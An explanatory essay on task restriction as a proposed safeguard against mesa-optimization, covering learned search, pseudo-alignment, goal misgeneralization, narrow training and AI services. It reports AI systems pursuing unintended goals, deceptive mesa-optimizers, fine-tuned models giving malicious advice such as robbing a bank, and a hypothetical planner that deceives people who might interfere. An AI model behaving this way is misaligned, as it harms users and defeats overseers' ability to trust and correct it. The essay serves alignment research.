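# Task restriction as a way to prevent unintended mesa-optimization

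## What the 2019 proposal says

Task restriction is a proposed AI safety measure in which developers train each system on a few similar tasks instead of a wide variety, in the hope that the system will not become an optimizer with a goal of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) proposed it in one short paragraph of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a long theoretical paper. Most of the paper concerns the danger that task restriction is meant to prevent.

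The danger arises because programmers do not write the inner workings of a modern AI model by hand. They choose a score that captures what they want, such as points in a game or correctly labelled images, and a learning algorithm, usually gradient descent, which changes the model's parameters little by little to improve the score. The finished model runs whatever procedure scored well. The paper argues that this procedure could sometimes itself be a search for ways to achieve a goal.

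### Optimizers that come out of training

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans, or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through parameter settings, and so is a planning program that compares possible plans. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. Its designer searched among possible ways to hold water.

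The bottle cap example comes from Filan's 2018 blog post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits it to the researcher Abram Demski. Filan was objecting to definitions based only on effects, under which a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity would be much lower without the system. By that test, the cap optimizes for water in the bottle, and Filan's liver optimizes his bank balance, since he would earn nothing without it. He concluded that a good definition has to refer to the algorithm inside the system. In a later review of the post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet produced an adequate one. Anyone who wants to keep search out of a model therefore lacks an exact test for whether search is there.

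Suppose gradient descent produces a network that is itself an optimizer. In the paper's terms, the training process is the base optimizer, and the score it improves is the base objective. The network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" serves as the opposite of "meta", one level below instead of one level above), and the objective by which it ranks its options is the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good results in training, not one a programmer wrote. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the network itself, considered as an algorithm, not to a smaller agent inside it.

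The proposal uses TreeQN to illustrate what such a network might compute. TreeQN is a reinforcement-learning agent (one that learns by trial and reward) whose designers built a tree search into it. It looks ahead along branching sequences of actions to estimate how good each next action is. A sufficiently expressive network might learn to do something similar without a built-in search. This would be learned search, a search or planning procedure that a model acquires in training and runs when people use it.

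A system's behaviour doesn't reliably show whether this has happened. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, the podcast that Filan hosts, Hubinger discussed OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. He guessed that, although it looked as if it was trying to win, it mostly ran a large collection of heuristics that training had selected because they win games, with little search and no very coherent internal objective. He guessed the same of most systems of the time, after first answering that he had no idea.

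The paper's other main illustration is biological evolution, which selects organisms roughly for how well they spread their genes. Plants rely on simple responses that evolution tuned directly, while humans plan for things like food, company or comfort, and seldom for the frequency of their genes in the population. A couple who decide not to have children may do well by their own objectives but badly by evolution's. In the paper's terms, evolution is a base optimizer, human brains are mesa-optimizers, and their objectives differ. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an "evocative analogy" that they do not expect to survive close scrutiny. On AXRP in 2021, Hubinger called humans a "relatively non-central" example, useful mainly because evolution is the only training process known to have produced a highly intelligent system. That claim was fair at the time, and the caution about the analogy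 still holds.

### Two safety problems

The authors separate two things that could go wrong. One is unintended optimization: training produces a powerful search procedure that nobody asked for, and the system takes extreme actions, outside the scope its developers had in mind, because those actions score well on its mesa-objective. The other is the inner alignment problem, which is about content. Even where a mesa-optimizer is acceptable, its mesa-objective may differ from the base objective. (A further mismatch, between the base objective and what people actually wanted, goes by the name of outer alignment.)

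Task restriction addresses unintended optimization by aiming for a model that contains no learned search. It offers no way to correct a mesa-objective once a mesa-optimizer exists. Prevention could eliminate the inner alignment problem, since a model that does not search has no mesa-objective to get wrong. Hubinger and colleagues add that if the base objective is slightly wrong, a model that is not an optimizer may be less likely to push it to a harmful extreme, so developers might not need a perfect base objective. They also note that unintended optimization, unlike inner misalignment, is not a failure of robustness. A model could perform well in every new situation and still be a mesa-optimizer, so good test results would not show that prevention had worked.

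A mesa-optimizer is hard to trust because it can be pseudo-aligned, meaning that its objective agrees with the intended one on the training data but not in all other situations. The paper's example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The base objective gives it 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. An agent with the objective of reaching anything red would earn the same reward. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the agent may go to the door or get lost. If it instead navigates competently to the red objects, it was pseudo-aligned all along. The training record could not have revealed this, because training selects on the agent's behavior, and both objectives led to the same behavior in the training mazes.

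Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a close counterpart. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in randomly generated mazes, then moved it to mazes that held a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, excluding cases where the only way to the gem led through the line. The agent had learned to pursue yellow objects, though its trainers may have meant it to pursue lines. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result and found that changing the random seed in training was enough to switch an agent's preference from colour to shape. Both experiments recorded only behaviour, so they don't show whether the agents searched for a route or followed learned reflexes. The results are good evidence that agents can learn unintended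 goals in this way, but no evidence that these agents were mesa-optimizers.

In another of their games, CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues always placed the reward, a coin, at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they later moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error. This result is awkward for the proposal, because more varied training helped the agent learn the intended goal, and task restriction makes training less varied.

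Restricting tasks does conflict with varying the training, but less than it seems to. CoinRun's levels were already highly varied, but not in the one feature that could distinguish "reach the coin" from "run to the right". A developer could keep the tasks few and still vary such features on purpose. Langosco and colleagues also point out that an agent needs fairly diverse training to acquire robust skills; without it, agents tend to memorize sequences of actions that fail elsewhere. Very narrow training might therefore produce a system that breaks down in an unfamiliar maze, which is usually less alarming than one that competently pursues the wrong goal. The second problem arises when training is varied enough to make the agent skilful but not enough to determine which goal it learns.

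### The paragraph on task restriction

The proposal appears in section 2.1 of the paper, which covers the kinds of task that favour mesa-optimizers. Tic-tac-toe does not favour them, because a few simple rules play it perfectly and search would add nothing, but human survival on the savanna apparently did. Hubinger and colleagues explain the difference in terms of optimization power, meaning how far a process narrows down the possibilities, measured in bits that each halve what is left. Performing a task reliably takes some minimum amount of optimization power, which can come from either the training process or the running model. Training has to prepare the model for every situation it might meet, so its optimization power is spread thinly when the situations differ. A model that searches can apply all of its optimization power to the situation at hand. Learned search therefore becomes more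 advantageous as the number of situations needing different policies grows, and Hubinger and colleagues also express this relation in a small formula.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" proposes task restriction in two sentences. It first suggests that, since diverse environments seem to make mesa-optimizers more probable, one way to make them less probable might be to "keep the tasks on which AI systems are trained highly restricted". It then suggests building many individual AI services that together offer what a single general-purpose system would, an idea from the researcher Eric Drexler, which might achieve the restriction "while still remaining competitive with other approaches".

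*Risks from Learned Optimization* makes this proposal very cautiously. It says that diverse environments seem to matter, that task restriction might help, and that services might be a way to achieve it. Restriction is meant to make mesa-optimizers less likely, not to rule them out. The paper does not specify how restricted "highly restricted" is, or what counts as one task. It also calls the link between diversity and mesa-optimization an "observation", which could mislead readers because nobody had observed it. The link is the conclusion of the argument about optimization power, and the paper describes the formula behind that argument as a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

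Hubinger and colleagues deliberately ran no experiments. They expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, so a test at the time would have needed an artificial set-up designed to induce it. They also doubted that anyone could interpret the result, because researchers could see so little of what happened inside neural networks and had no precise definition of "optimizer". These were reasonable grounds for writing a theoretical paper, but without experiments it supports task restriction only by argument. Its conclusion describes the whole work as "still only speculative".

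The claim about competitiveness has even less support. A safer way of building AI helps little if it costs far more or performs far worse than the usual way, because developers will be tempted to use the usual way instead. The paper does not estimate what a collection of narrow services would cost or compare its performance with that of AI built the usual way. It concedes in a later section that a service could itself be a mesa-optimizer.

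Just before proposing the restriction, the paper describes a second route to learned search. Training tends to favour simple models, and a general search procedure can be a compact substitute for a long list of specific instructions. For example, listing every turn in a long, complicated maze takes a lot of description, while a program that can solve any maze is fairly short. If the pressure towards short programs is strong enough, training might produce the general maze-solver even if it used only one maze. Task restriction removes the pressure towards search that comes from varied tasks, but does not obviously remove the pressure that comes from favouring simple models. A developer who relies on it would therefore want the tasks to be solvable by simple rules as well as few in number.

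### The paper's other suggestions

The paper also tentatively suggests three other ways to discourage mesa-optimizers. The first is to penalize models for taking longer to run, so that more of the work happens during training. The second is to program a search procedure into the system by hand, which reduces the need for a learned one. The third is to favor tasks that don't require modeling humans, because people often act as optimizers and a system that can reason about them might reuse that machinery to pursue its own objectives. The first measure changes how training scores the system, the second changes the system itself, and the third, like task restriction, changes what developers train it to do.

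All three measures have problems. Avoiding human models is hard because, as the authors note, such models may help with any task whose training data people produced, including all ordinary text. A reader commenting on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of the paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, objected that a system with hard-coded search could still learn the wrong objective. The reader was told that the measure was meant only to prevent mesa-optimization, not to ensure alignment.

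The time penalty has been examined most closely. Hubinger and colleagues noted that it also has a drawback. If a mesa-optimizer arises anyway, the penalty favours one that pursues a rough proxy for the base objective, because a proxy is quicker to compute. In a follow-up post, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger argued that even the fastest possible solution to a task could be deceptive, in the sense of performing well in training and harmfully later. His counterexample is a family of tasks so varied that the fastest way to handle them all is to train a new model for each one on the spot. The program that does the training is as fast as possible, but the models it trains need not be fast or safe, and if one of them is deceptive, so is the whole program. He concluded that a time penalty "can't be the entire solution", though it might be part of one. The counterexample depends on merging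 many different tasks into one very diverse task, so it leaves open whether a time penalty would work better in a system whose tasks stay few and similar.

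## Deciding how narrow the training must be

*Risks from Learned Optimization* has no real guide to how narrow training must be. The closest thing is Hubinger and colleagues' formula for how optimization power is divided between training and the running model. Nobody can measure its quantities in a real training run, but it shows what a developer would have to limit and what they would give up by doing so.

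### The formula

Suppose a system will face N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy (a rule for choosing actions). N is the task diversity. Training supplies a total of P bits of optimization power, which Hubinger and colleagues assume is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. It is not obvious what a bit means for gradient descent, but commenters on the forum version of their paper settled on counting the halvings needed to get from the set of all parameter settings to the set that scores at least as well as the trained model. If one setting in 1,024 scores at least as well, training has supplied 10 bits.

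The trained model may also search when it runs. Let x be the number of bits that this search applies to the situation at hand, and let f(x) be the number of bits that training must spend to produce a model capable of that much search. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning the model's ready-made responses. Tuning is divided among the situations, so each gets only (P − f(x))/N, while search contributes its full x bits to every one. The total for each situation is the sum of the two, and the paper assumes that training arrives at the amount of search that makes the total largest:

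x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x))/N + x ], where f(x) cannot exceed P.

"Argmax" means the value of x that makes the expression in brackets largest. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero while x stays the same, so diversity favours search.

The formula also gives a threshold number of situations above which search is worthwhile. A model without search gets P/N bits per situation, assuming that it uses no training on search, so f(0) = 0. A model with x bits of search does better when x is greater than f(x)/N, or equivalently when N is greater than f(x)/x, the amount of training needed per bit of search. The threshold is therefore the lowest value of f(x)/x that training can achieve. P only limits how much search training can produce, so in this model longer training never makes search less attractive.

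### A worked example

As a hypothetical example not taken from the paper, let P be 10,000 bits and let f(x) be 1,000 + 10x² for any positive x. Acquiring any search procedure takes the first 1,000 bits, and the second term means that each further bit of search power requires more than the last. The ratio f(x)/x is lowest at x = 10, where it equals 200. At N = 200, tuning alone and the best search option both give 50 bits per situation. For larger N, search gives more.

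At N = 100, tuning alone gives each situation 100 bits, while the best search option gives 92.5, so training should produce a model that doesn't search. At N = 1,000, tuning alone gives each situation only 10 bits, while a model that uses the whole budget for search reaches x = 30 and gives each situation 30 bits.

Suppose a developer wants to do the larger job without search and divides the 1,000 situations and 10,000 bits equally among several systems.

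| Systems | Situations each | Training bits each | Best amount of search | Total bits per situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 500 | 5,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 200 | 2,000 | 0 or 10 (a tie) | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |

With ten systems, none of them searches, because the fixed number of bits that search requires would use up each system's 1,000 and leave none for the searching itself. But each situation now gets 10 bits instead of 30. Regaining the 30 bits by tuning would take 3,000 bits per system, or 30,000 in total, which is three times the original budget. Even then the systems wouldn't search, because 100 situations are too few to make search worthwhile at any budget. Splitting the job in two is a poor compromise here, because it gives up a third of the performance and both systems still search.

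The loss does not depend on the chosen numbers. If k equal systems share the job, each has P/k bits for N/k situations, and the total for each situation becomes

(P/k − f(x))/(N/k) + x = (P − k·f(x))/N + x.

This is the original formula with f multiplied by k. A single system has to acquire search only once and can use it everywhere, while k separate systems would each have to acquire it. Tuning without search still gives P/N, however many systems share the work. If search was worthwhile in the undivided system, that system was getting more than P/N, so in this model a split that removes the search always lowers performance to P/N. Hubinger and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and it is in tension with their suggestion that a collection of narrow services might stay competitive, though real narrow systems have advantages and disadvantages that the formula leaves out.

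The loss matters less if the job doesn't need the extra bits. The paper starts from the premise that a given level of performance takes some minimum amount of optimization power, although the formula counts every additional bit as useful. If 10 bits per situation are enough, the ten narrow systems can do the job and nothing needed is lost. Restriction therefore sacrifices little on tasks that tuned responses already handle well enough, but a lot on tasks where people would want a searching system because it does better.

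### What counts as a situation

A developer has to know N to use the threshold, but the paper acknowledges in a footnote that its definition of N is "somewhat vague". For example, one environment might always have the same broad features but completely random details, while another might contain two kinds of situation, each fairly uniform but very different from the other. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear which has the larger N. They suggest holding diversity constant at every level of description except one and considering what happens as it varies there. A developer could use this method to compare two versions of the same training set, but not to determine whether a particular training set is narrow enough.

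The ordinary sense of "task" is a poor guide to how narrow training is. Chess is a single task, yet the paper lists it with Go and shogi as a diverse, branching environment that favours search. A company could train a system on chess alone, call the training highly restricted, and still have an enormous N. In practice, a network trained only on the puzzle game Sokoban learned to plan ahead.

Counting tasks can also overestimate N. A commenter on the forum version pointed to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which did well at many tasks with the same policy of predicting the next piece of text. The commenter thought, without being completely sure, that such cases break the assumption that each task needs a distinct policy. They do, because if a thousand tasks share one policy, tuning for one helps all of them, and the relevant N is 1. The number of tasks is therefore weak evidence of how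 much pressure there is towards search or how safe the training is. A developer should count the different policies that good performance requires, which is much harder than counting tasks. Splitting up tasks that share a policy would waste training without lowering N.

### The price of search

The formula also assumes that f(x) is the same in every environment, on the grounds that a search procedure is general and looks much the same wherever it runs. One commenter called this "blatantly false" for anything resembling a realistic optimizer. A useful search procedure contains knowledge of its domain, so it doesn't repeat work already done in training, and some problems become easy when they have a particular structure. The commenter's example was SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. No known method solves every case in polynomial time,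 but fast methods exist for 2-SAT, the version in which each condition involves at most two variables.

One of the paper's authors accepted that the difficulty of acquiring a given amount of optimization varies between environments, and agreed to soften the footnote, which now says "relatively independent". The author still argued that environments probably differ mostly in how much optimization they need. The commenter had the opposite intuition "quite strongly", and they did not resolve the disagreement.

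This disagreement matters more for task restriction than either of them noted. Splitting a job among k systems discourages search because it multiplies the effort of learning search by k, but search might also be easier to learn in narrow domains. If each of the ten systems in the example could learn search with a tenth of the original effort, the two factors would cancel. All ten would search with 30 bits, as the single system did, and the developer would have ten mesa-optimizers instead of one. The formula assumes an answer to whether narrowing a domain reduces the effort of learning search faster than it reduces the usefulness of search, but that is an empirical question.

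A longer argument in the same thread concerned whether demanding tasks need learned search at all. The paper had suggested that a network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. A commenter disagreed, arguing that with enough capacity and training, a very large bundle of heuristics could play well, and that enlarging a model that did search might even make it stop. A co-author replied that it was a matter of degree, since heuristics can do fairly well in a diverse environment but adding optimization does better. Another participant then described a game that heuristics seem unable to play well. Players take turns adding one of two letters to a string, a cryptographic hash function scrambles the string after each turn, and one bit of the final result decides the winner. The scrambling leaves no usable pattern, so a player apparently has to try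 out the possible continuations. The first commenter conceded the case and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not define them.

The hash game illustrates that N does not measure whether a task has regularities that a rule can exploit. If two tasks involve equally many situations, tuning achieves much more on the one with such regularities. When choosing where to draw the boundaries of a narrow system, a developer should prefer tasks that have them, even if that means a longer list of tasks.

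### When a single maze might be enough

Under the formula, training on a single situation should almost never produce search. With N = 1, training favors search only if it can gain a bit of optimization power from search by using less than one bit of its own, whereas in the example it needs at least 200. Yet in the paper's case of a single long maze, a general maze-solver has a shorter description than a list of turns, which suggests that search could arise even at N = 1. The two results differ because the formula counts only optimization power and leaves out any preference for simple models. If that preference is strong, no amount of task restriction is enough by itself to prevent search.

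The maze illustrates the paper's general case for search as a compact policy. How strong that case is depends on what "simple" means for gradient descent. The 2022 forum post *inner search processes are not compute efficient* argues that the case relies on the wrong kind of simplicity. Description length ignores running time, so a very short program counts as simple even if it would run until the end of the universe. The post's extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. Gradient descent, however, adjusts a network that has a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory, and any computation the network spends comparing candidates is unavailable for running a better policy directly. For the single maze, this suggests that a network that can store the turns would gain little by working them out again.

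This is a good reply to the argument from compactness, but the post concedes that search may still win in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, where search carries little or no penalty. That case matters most to task restriction, and it leaves room for the 2019 paper's claim that varied environments can favour search. The post's argument is also weaker for systems that can extend their own computation. Hubinger and colleagues expected that a model able to save intermediate results and return to them would be less constrained by time, and so more likely to search. Today's language models can do this by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A developer who wants the fixed-budget argument to apply would have to limit the length of the computation as well as the range of tasks.

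### World models and the length of goals

Search is useful only if the system can identify its options, predict where each would lead and judge the results. One commenter on the 2019 post doubted that a learned optimizer would do all three well enough. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) addresses prediction. It proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of long goals must have learned a world model, which approximates the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another.

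The theorem has exact conditions. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities don't change over time. The agent observes the state fully and never acts at random. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice among several such sequences, and the depth n is the length of the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, where n is greater than 1, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. Anyone who can query the agent's choices can then estimate the probability p of any transition with an error of at most

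√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 if the agent has no shortfall (δ = 0). At depth 2, the bound is about 0.71, which is uninformative. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires depth 101.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot will attempt the same grasp 20 times. It can meet its goal either by taking action A first and then succeeding at most k times, or by taking action B first and then succeeding more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely option. An observer can estimate how often the grasp succeeds by repeating the bet with different values of k and noting where the agent switches from B to A.

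For task restriction, the number of goals matters less than their length. The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only n of those goals to estimate a given transition. A second theorem covers agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their first action. Such an agent can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, so it doesn't need a world model. A developer who wants to avoid forcing a model to learn one should therefore keep goals short, not just few. A short-sighted agent may still have a world model, since the second theorem shows only that competence doesn't require one.

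*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that can't fully observe the state. The second extension is limited because the goals still refer to the true state, which the agent may be unable to see. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, an optimal agent needs no knowledge of the environment. More important for narrow systems, Cifuentes proved that for deterministic agents, goals with just two alternatives are enough, such as "make this transition happen r times running, or make it fail s times running". The error then shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem. So the argument can apply to agents that are not very general.

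Real specialists are good at some goals and hopeless at others, so they don't meet the original condition. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and could still recover the transition probabilities with low average error, although every agent failed completely at some goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a proof that requires good performance only on average over a specified family of tests. What the agent must represent then depends on what those tests distinguish, and goals of depth 1 again require no accurate model. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides guarantees for individual transitions. If an agent performs nearly optimally on goals that isolate a transition, its choices imply an accurate estimate of that transition, whatever it gets wrong elsewhere. On this evidence, narrow training with long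 goals would still produce a world model, though a partial one that is accurate where the system is competent.

A world model predicts what an action would do, but a mesa-optimizer must also generate candidates, compare them by an objective and act on the best one. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, a planner could compute in advance a table of the best action for every state and goal. Anyone who queried the table could work out the transition probabilities, but looking up an entry involves no search. The theorems therefore don't confirm the 2019 claim that diversity produces mesa-optimizers.

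Long goals could make search easier to learn. If the model must already learn how its environment behaves to perform well, and a search procedure can use that knowledge, then adding search takes fewer bits and the fixed term in f(x) shrinks. In the worked example, reducing that term from 1,000 bits to 250 lowers the threshold from 200 situations to 100. A system with long goals might therefore have to be limited to half as many situations to stay free of search, although no theorem yet shows that gradient descent would reuse the knowledge.

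## Building narrow systems and what they cost

A developer who has settled on a narrow set of tasks can train a new network on those tasks alone, or cut down or fine-tune a general model. Only the first option clearly keeps the training narrow, and developers seldom choose it. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, note that most specialised models today are general models with some extra training on one task. Their experiments suggest some reasons for this.

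### Training from scratch

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to test when narrow training works. Each input has 64 task bits and four control bits. The control bits indicate which subtask to solve, but the network has to learn which task bits matter. In each of the four simple subtasks, it must compute the parity of a different set of four task bits, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. In a composite subtask, signalled by turning on all four control bits, it must compute the parity of all 16 of those task bits.

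The researchers trained 40 small networks on an equal mixture of the five subtasks and 40 on the composite subtask alone. Of the networks trained on the mixture, 27 learned the composite subtask within two billion examples, usually in fewer than 200 million. None of the networks trained on the composite subtask alone learned it within two billion examples, even though it made up all of their examples rather than a fifth.

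The difference arises because a network that tracks 15 of the 16 bits still predicts their parity no better than chance, so gradient descent has almost no signal to follow. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has learned the simple subtasks already computes four small parities and only has to combine them, which is a problem with four inputs. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer computes the small parities and the second combines them. Consistent with this, networks with two hidden layers learned much faster than networks with one, and only 19 in 40 of the one-layer networks succeeded.

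The result shows a gap in the 2019 formula, which divides training among situations as if practice on one never helped with another. A developer who removed the four easy subtasks to reduce task diversity would have lost the hard skill as well. Still, the extra training was quite narrow, since it consisted of four prerequisites, and a developer who knew the prerequisites of a real skill could add only those. Nobody has such a list for a skill like medical diagnosis, but a very broad training set probably covers most of the prerequisites without anyone having to identify them.

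Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show such strong effects. They point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a huge body of text. In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues for building specialised tools instead of general agents. But he writes that although fairly small systems can drive with fair reliability, reaching the level needed for safety takes extensive knowledge of the world. Narrowly trained systems may therefore handle ordinary cases well but fail on rare ones.

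### Cutting down a general model

Pruning deletes parts of a trained network and usually retrains the rest. Distillation trains a smaller network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Michaud and colleagues compared both with training from scratch, first on recognising handwritten even digits. For a network of a given size, pruning generally required fewer examples to reach 97% accuracy, and it was the only method that consistently worked with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

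They then tried to make a language model that specialised in Python code. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model from Meta, and retrained it on Python files. For a given model size and amount of data, this worked much better than training a new network or distilling one from a larger Llama model. They call this finding tentative, partly because they did not adjust the training settings for each model size.

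The comparison assumes that the general model already exists. Pruning costs the developer little because someone else has paid for the broad training. But task restriction tries to avoid broad training, and if that training produced a search procedure, the pruned model may inherit it.

Pruning is also an unreliable way to remove unwanted skills. Michaud and colleagues trained parity networks on two unrelated composite skills, then pruned them as much as they could while preserving one. A little retraining could often bring back part of the other, because the two skills shared neurons. The amount of overlap depended on the random seed. In these small networks, the unwanted skill could no longer be recovered after an extra round of training that pushed whole neurons towards zero.

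The results for the language model were less encouraging. After retraining, deleting random components worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python, so the researchers found no separate set of "Python neurons" to keep. They also tested the pruned digit and language networks only on the chosen task. The experiments therefore support pruning as a way to make efficient specialists, but provide little evidence about whether those specialists are narrow. A search procedure that served many tasks could be especially hard to prune away, since the task the developer wants to keep might also depend on it.

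Distillation into a fresh network is closer to the 2019 proposal, because the new network trains only on the narrow task. It learns to copy a teacher that may search, but it can do this without searching if ready-made responses can reproduce the teacher's answers.

Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether general models' ability comes from a large collection of task-specific circuits or from a single unified algorithm, which matters for all these methods. If it comes from separate circuits, a developer should be able to transfer the relevant ones into a competent specialist. If it comes from a single algorithm, a narrow system as strong as a general one could be difficult to make. Learned search is one candidate for such an algorithm, and if it is the right one, removing the search would remove much of the competence.

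### Fine-tuning a general model

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It can turn a general language model into a legal or coding assistant, but the model has already trained on an enormous variety of text. By the 2019 paper's reasoning, that earlier training pushed the model towards search. There is no reason to expect a few thousand examples of one task to remove a search procedure the model has already learned, so fine-tuning is not task restriction in the paper's sense.

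Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can also have broad effects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), the reported rate of such answers was roughly 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

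*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers in any of them caused broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared in several domains under reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score that rewarded wrong answers.

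Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. On this account, narrow training amplifies a character the model had already learned from its broad training data.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model's whole persona changes. They found that misbehaviour was strongest on prompts that the original model represented as similar to the fine-tuning data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance from that data and harmfulness. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced the misalignment by 52.5% on average without changing the content. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect sensitive to superficial features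 of the data. In its experiments, differences in response length largely explained why a handful of good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. This is a reason for caution about quick repairs, including the one reported by Wang and colleagues, in which 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

None of these experiments tested for learned search, and most used deliberately bad training data. They don't imply that fine-tuning a model on one honest task will make it dangerous, but they undermine the assumption that fine-tuning on one task changes only how a model does that task. Narrowness may still offer some protection, since *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains made broad misalignment worse.

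### Assembling services

A narrow system does only a small part of what people want from AI. *Risks from Learned Optimization* took its answer to this problem from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report on how advanced AI might develop. Drexler observes that people value AI for the services it performs, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. No single service requires every possible ability, so different systems can provide different services. New demands will keep arising, but developing a new service is itself a task that AI can increasingly automate. A collection that includes services for building services could therefore expand to cover any task, without any single system being able to do everything.

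Drexler concludes that general-purpose agents "offer no compelling value". Separate services would also be easier to manage, because developers could test each component, reuse the reliable ones and have independent systems check each other's work. He adds that strong optimization for a bounded task discourages a system from spending resources on anything else, leaving it "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This is a fair argument against off-task scheming, but not against mesa-optimizers in general, because the same pressure would preserve a search procedure that helps with the assigned task.

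A larger mismatch between Drexler's proposal and Hubinger and colleagues' use of it is that Drexler limits what services do, not how varied their training is. He argues that a system can have broad knowledge of the world and still perform a bounded task safely. His example is machine translation, where systems were already trained on open-ended collections of text. Such a translator is a service in Drexler's sense, but its training is not highly restricted. Even if his services could compete with general agents, services with narrow training might not.

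Language models widened this mismatch. After the release of GPT-4, Drexler revisited his report and acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single general technology now translated, summarised and wrote code. He thought that this still fitted his picture, because developers could adapt a general model to a focused role through fine-tuning and prompts. He still considered a single powerful agent riskier and harder to build than an equally capable organisation of task-focused agents, though he conceded that general agents now looked easier to reach than before. This may be a good defence of AI services, but it does not support narrow training, because developers would start with a general model.

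In his 2019 forum summary of the report, Rohin Shah questioned whether services can compete at all. He argued that in deep learning, a system trained end to end on a whole job tends to beat one that people assemble from separate parts, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing. He expected services to come first, but a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it. Drexler holds that end-to-end training can produce the individual services, and that combining focused abilities is the best way to get broad ones. The development of language models so far supports Shah's view, at least for work done in text.

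Critics have also argued that many jobs use the same mental abilities, so it is more efficient to develop those abilities once. The formula for dividing optimization power gave a similar result, since several systems that each need search must each learn it. Someone must also combine the services. A coordinator able to handle unfamiliar problems would need a broad understanding of the world and perhaps long plans, so learned search would be likely to develop there. Defenders can reply that the coordinator could also consist of bounded services, with people making the important decisions, but this returns to the original disagreement about whether such an arrangement would perform well enough.

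In the comments on Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai saw no reason why a bounded planning service, asked for a way to cure cancer, couldn't produce a plan that included deceiving people who might interfere. Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would then belong to the plan and not to the service, which felt easier to deal with, though he couldn't really say why. Dai also worried that the services most useful for safety might arrive late. For example, forecasting how disruptive a new technology will be seems to take general reasoning, and by the time AI can do that, it may already have produced many risky technologies. Shah agreed that crucial safety services might depend on many others coming first.

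Broad ability also helps with routine work. A system that answers Amazon customers' questions can give better help if it understands the website's code, because a customer may have run into a bug. When the job also includes unusual refunds, angry messages and faults that nobody has seen before, it starts to require a fairly general system. Companies that choose systems by their results will therefore tend to buy general ones.

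Supporters of services respond to this economic pressure by arguing that human review need not slow a system much if AI does most of the thinking, and that company spending on bounded services diverts money from general agents. These arguments make sense where services perform nearly as well as a general system, but they would not persuade a company to accept a much worse product.

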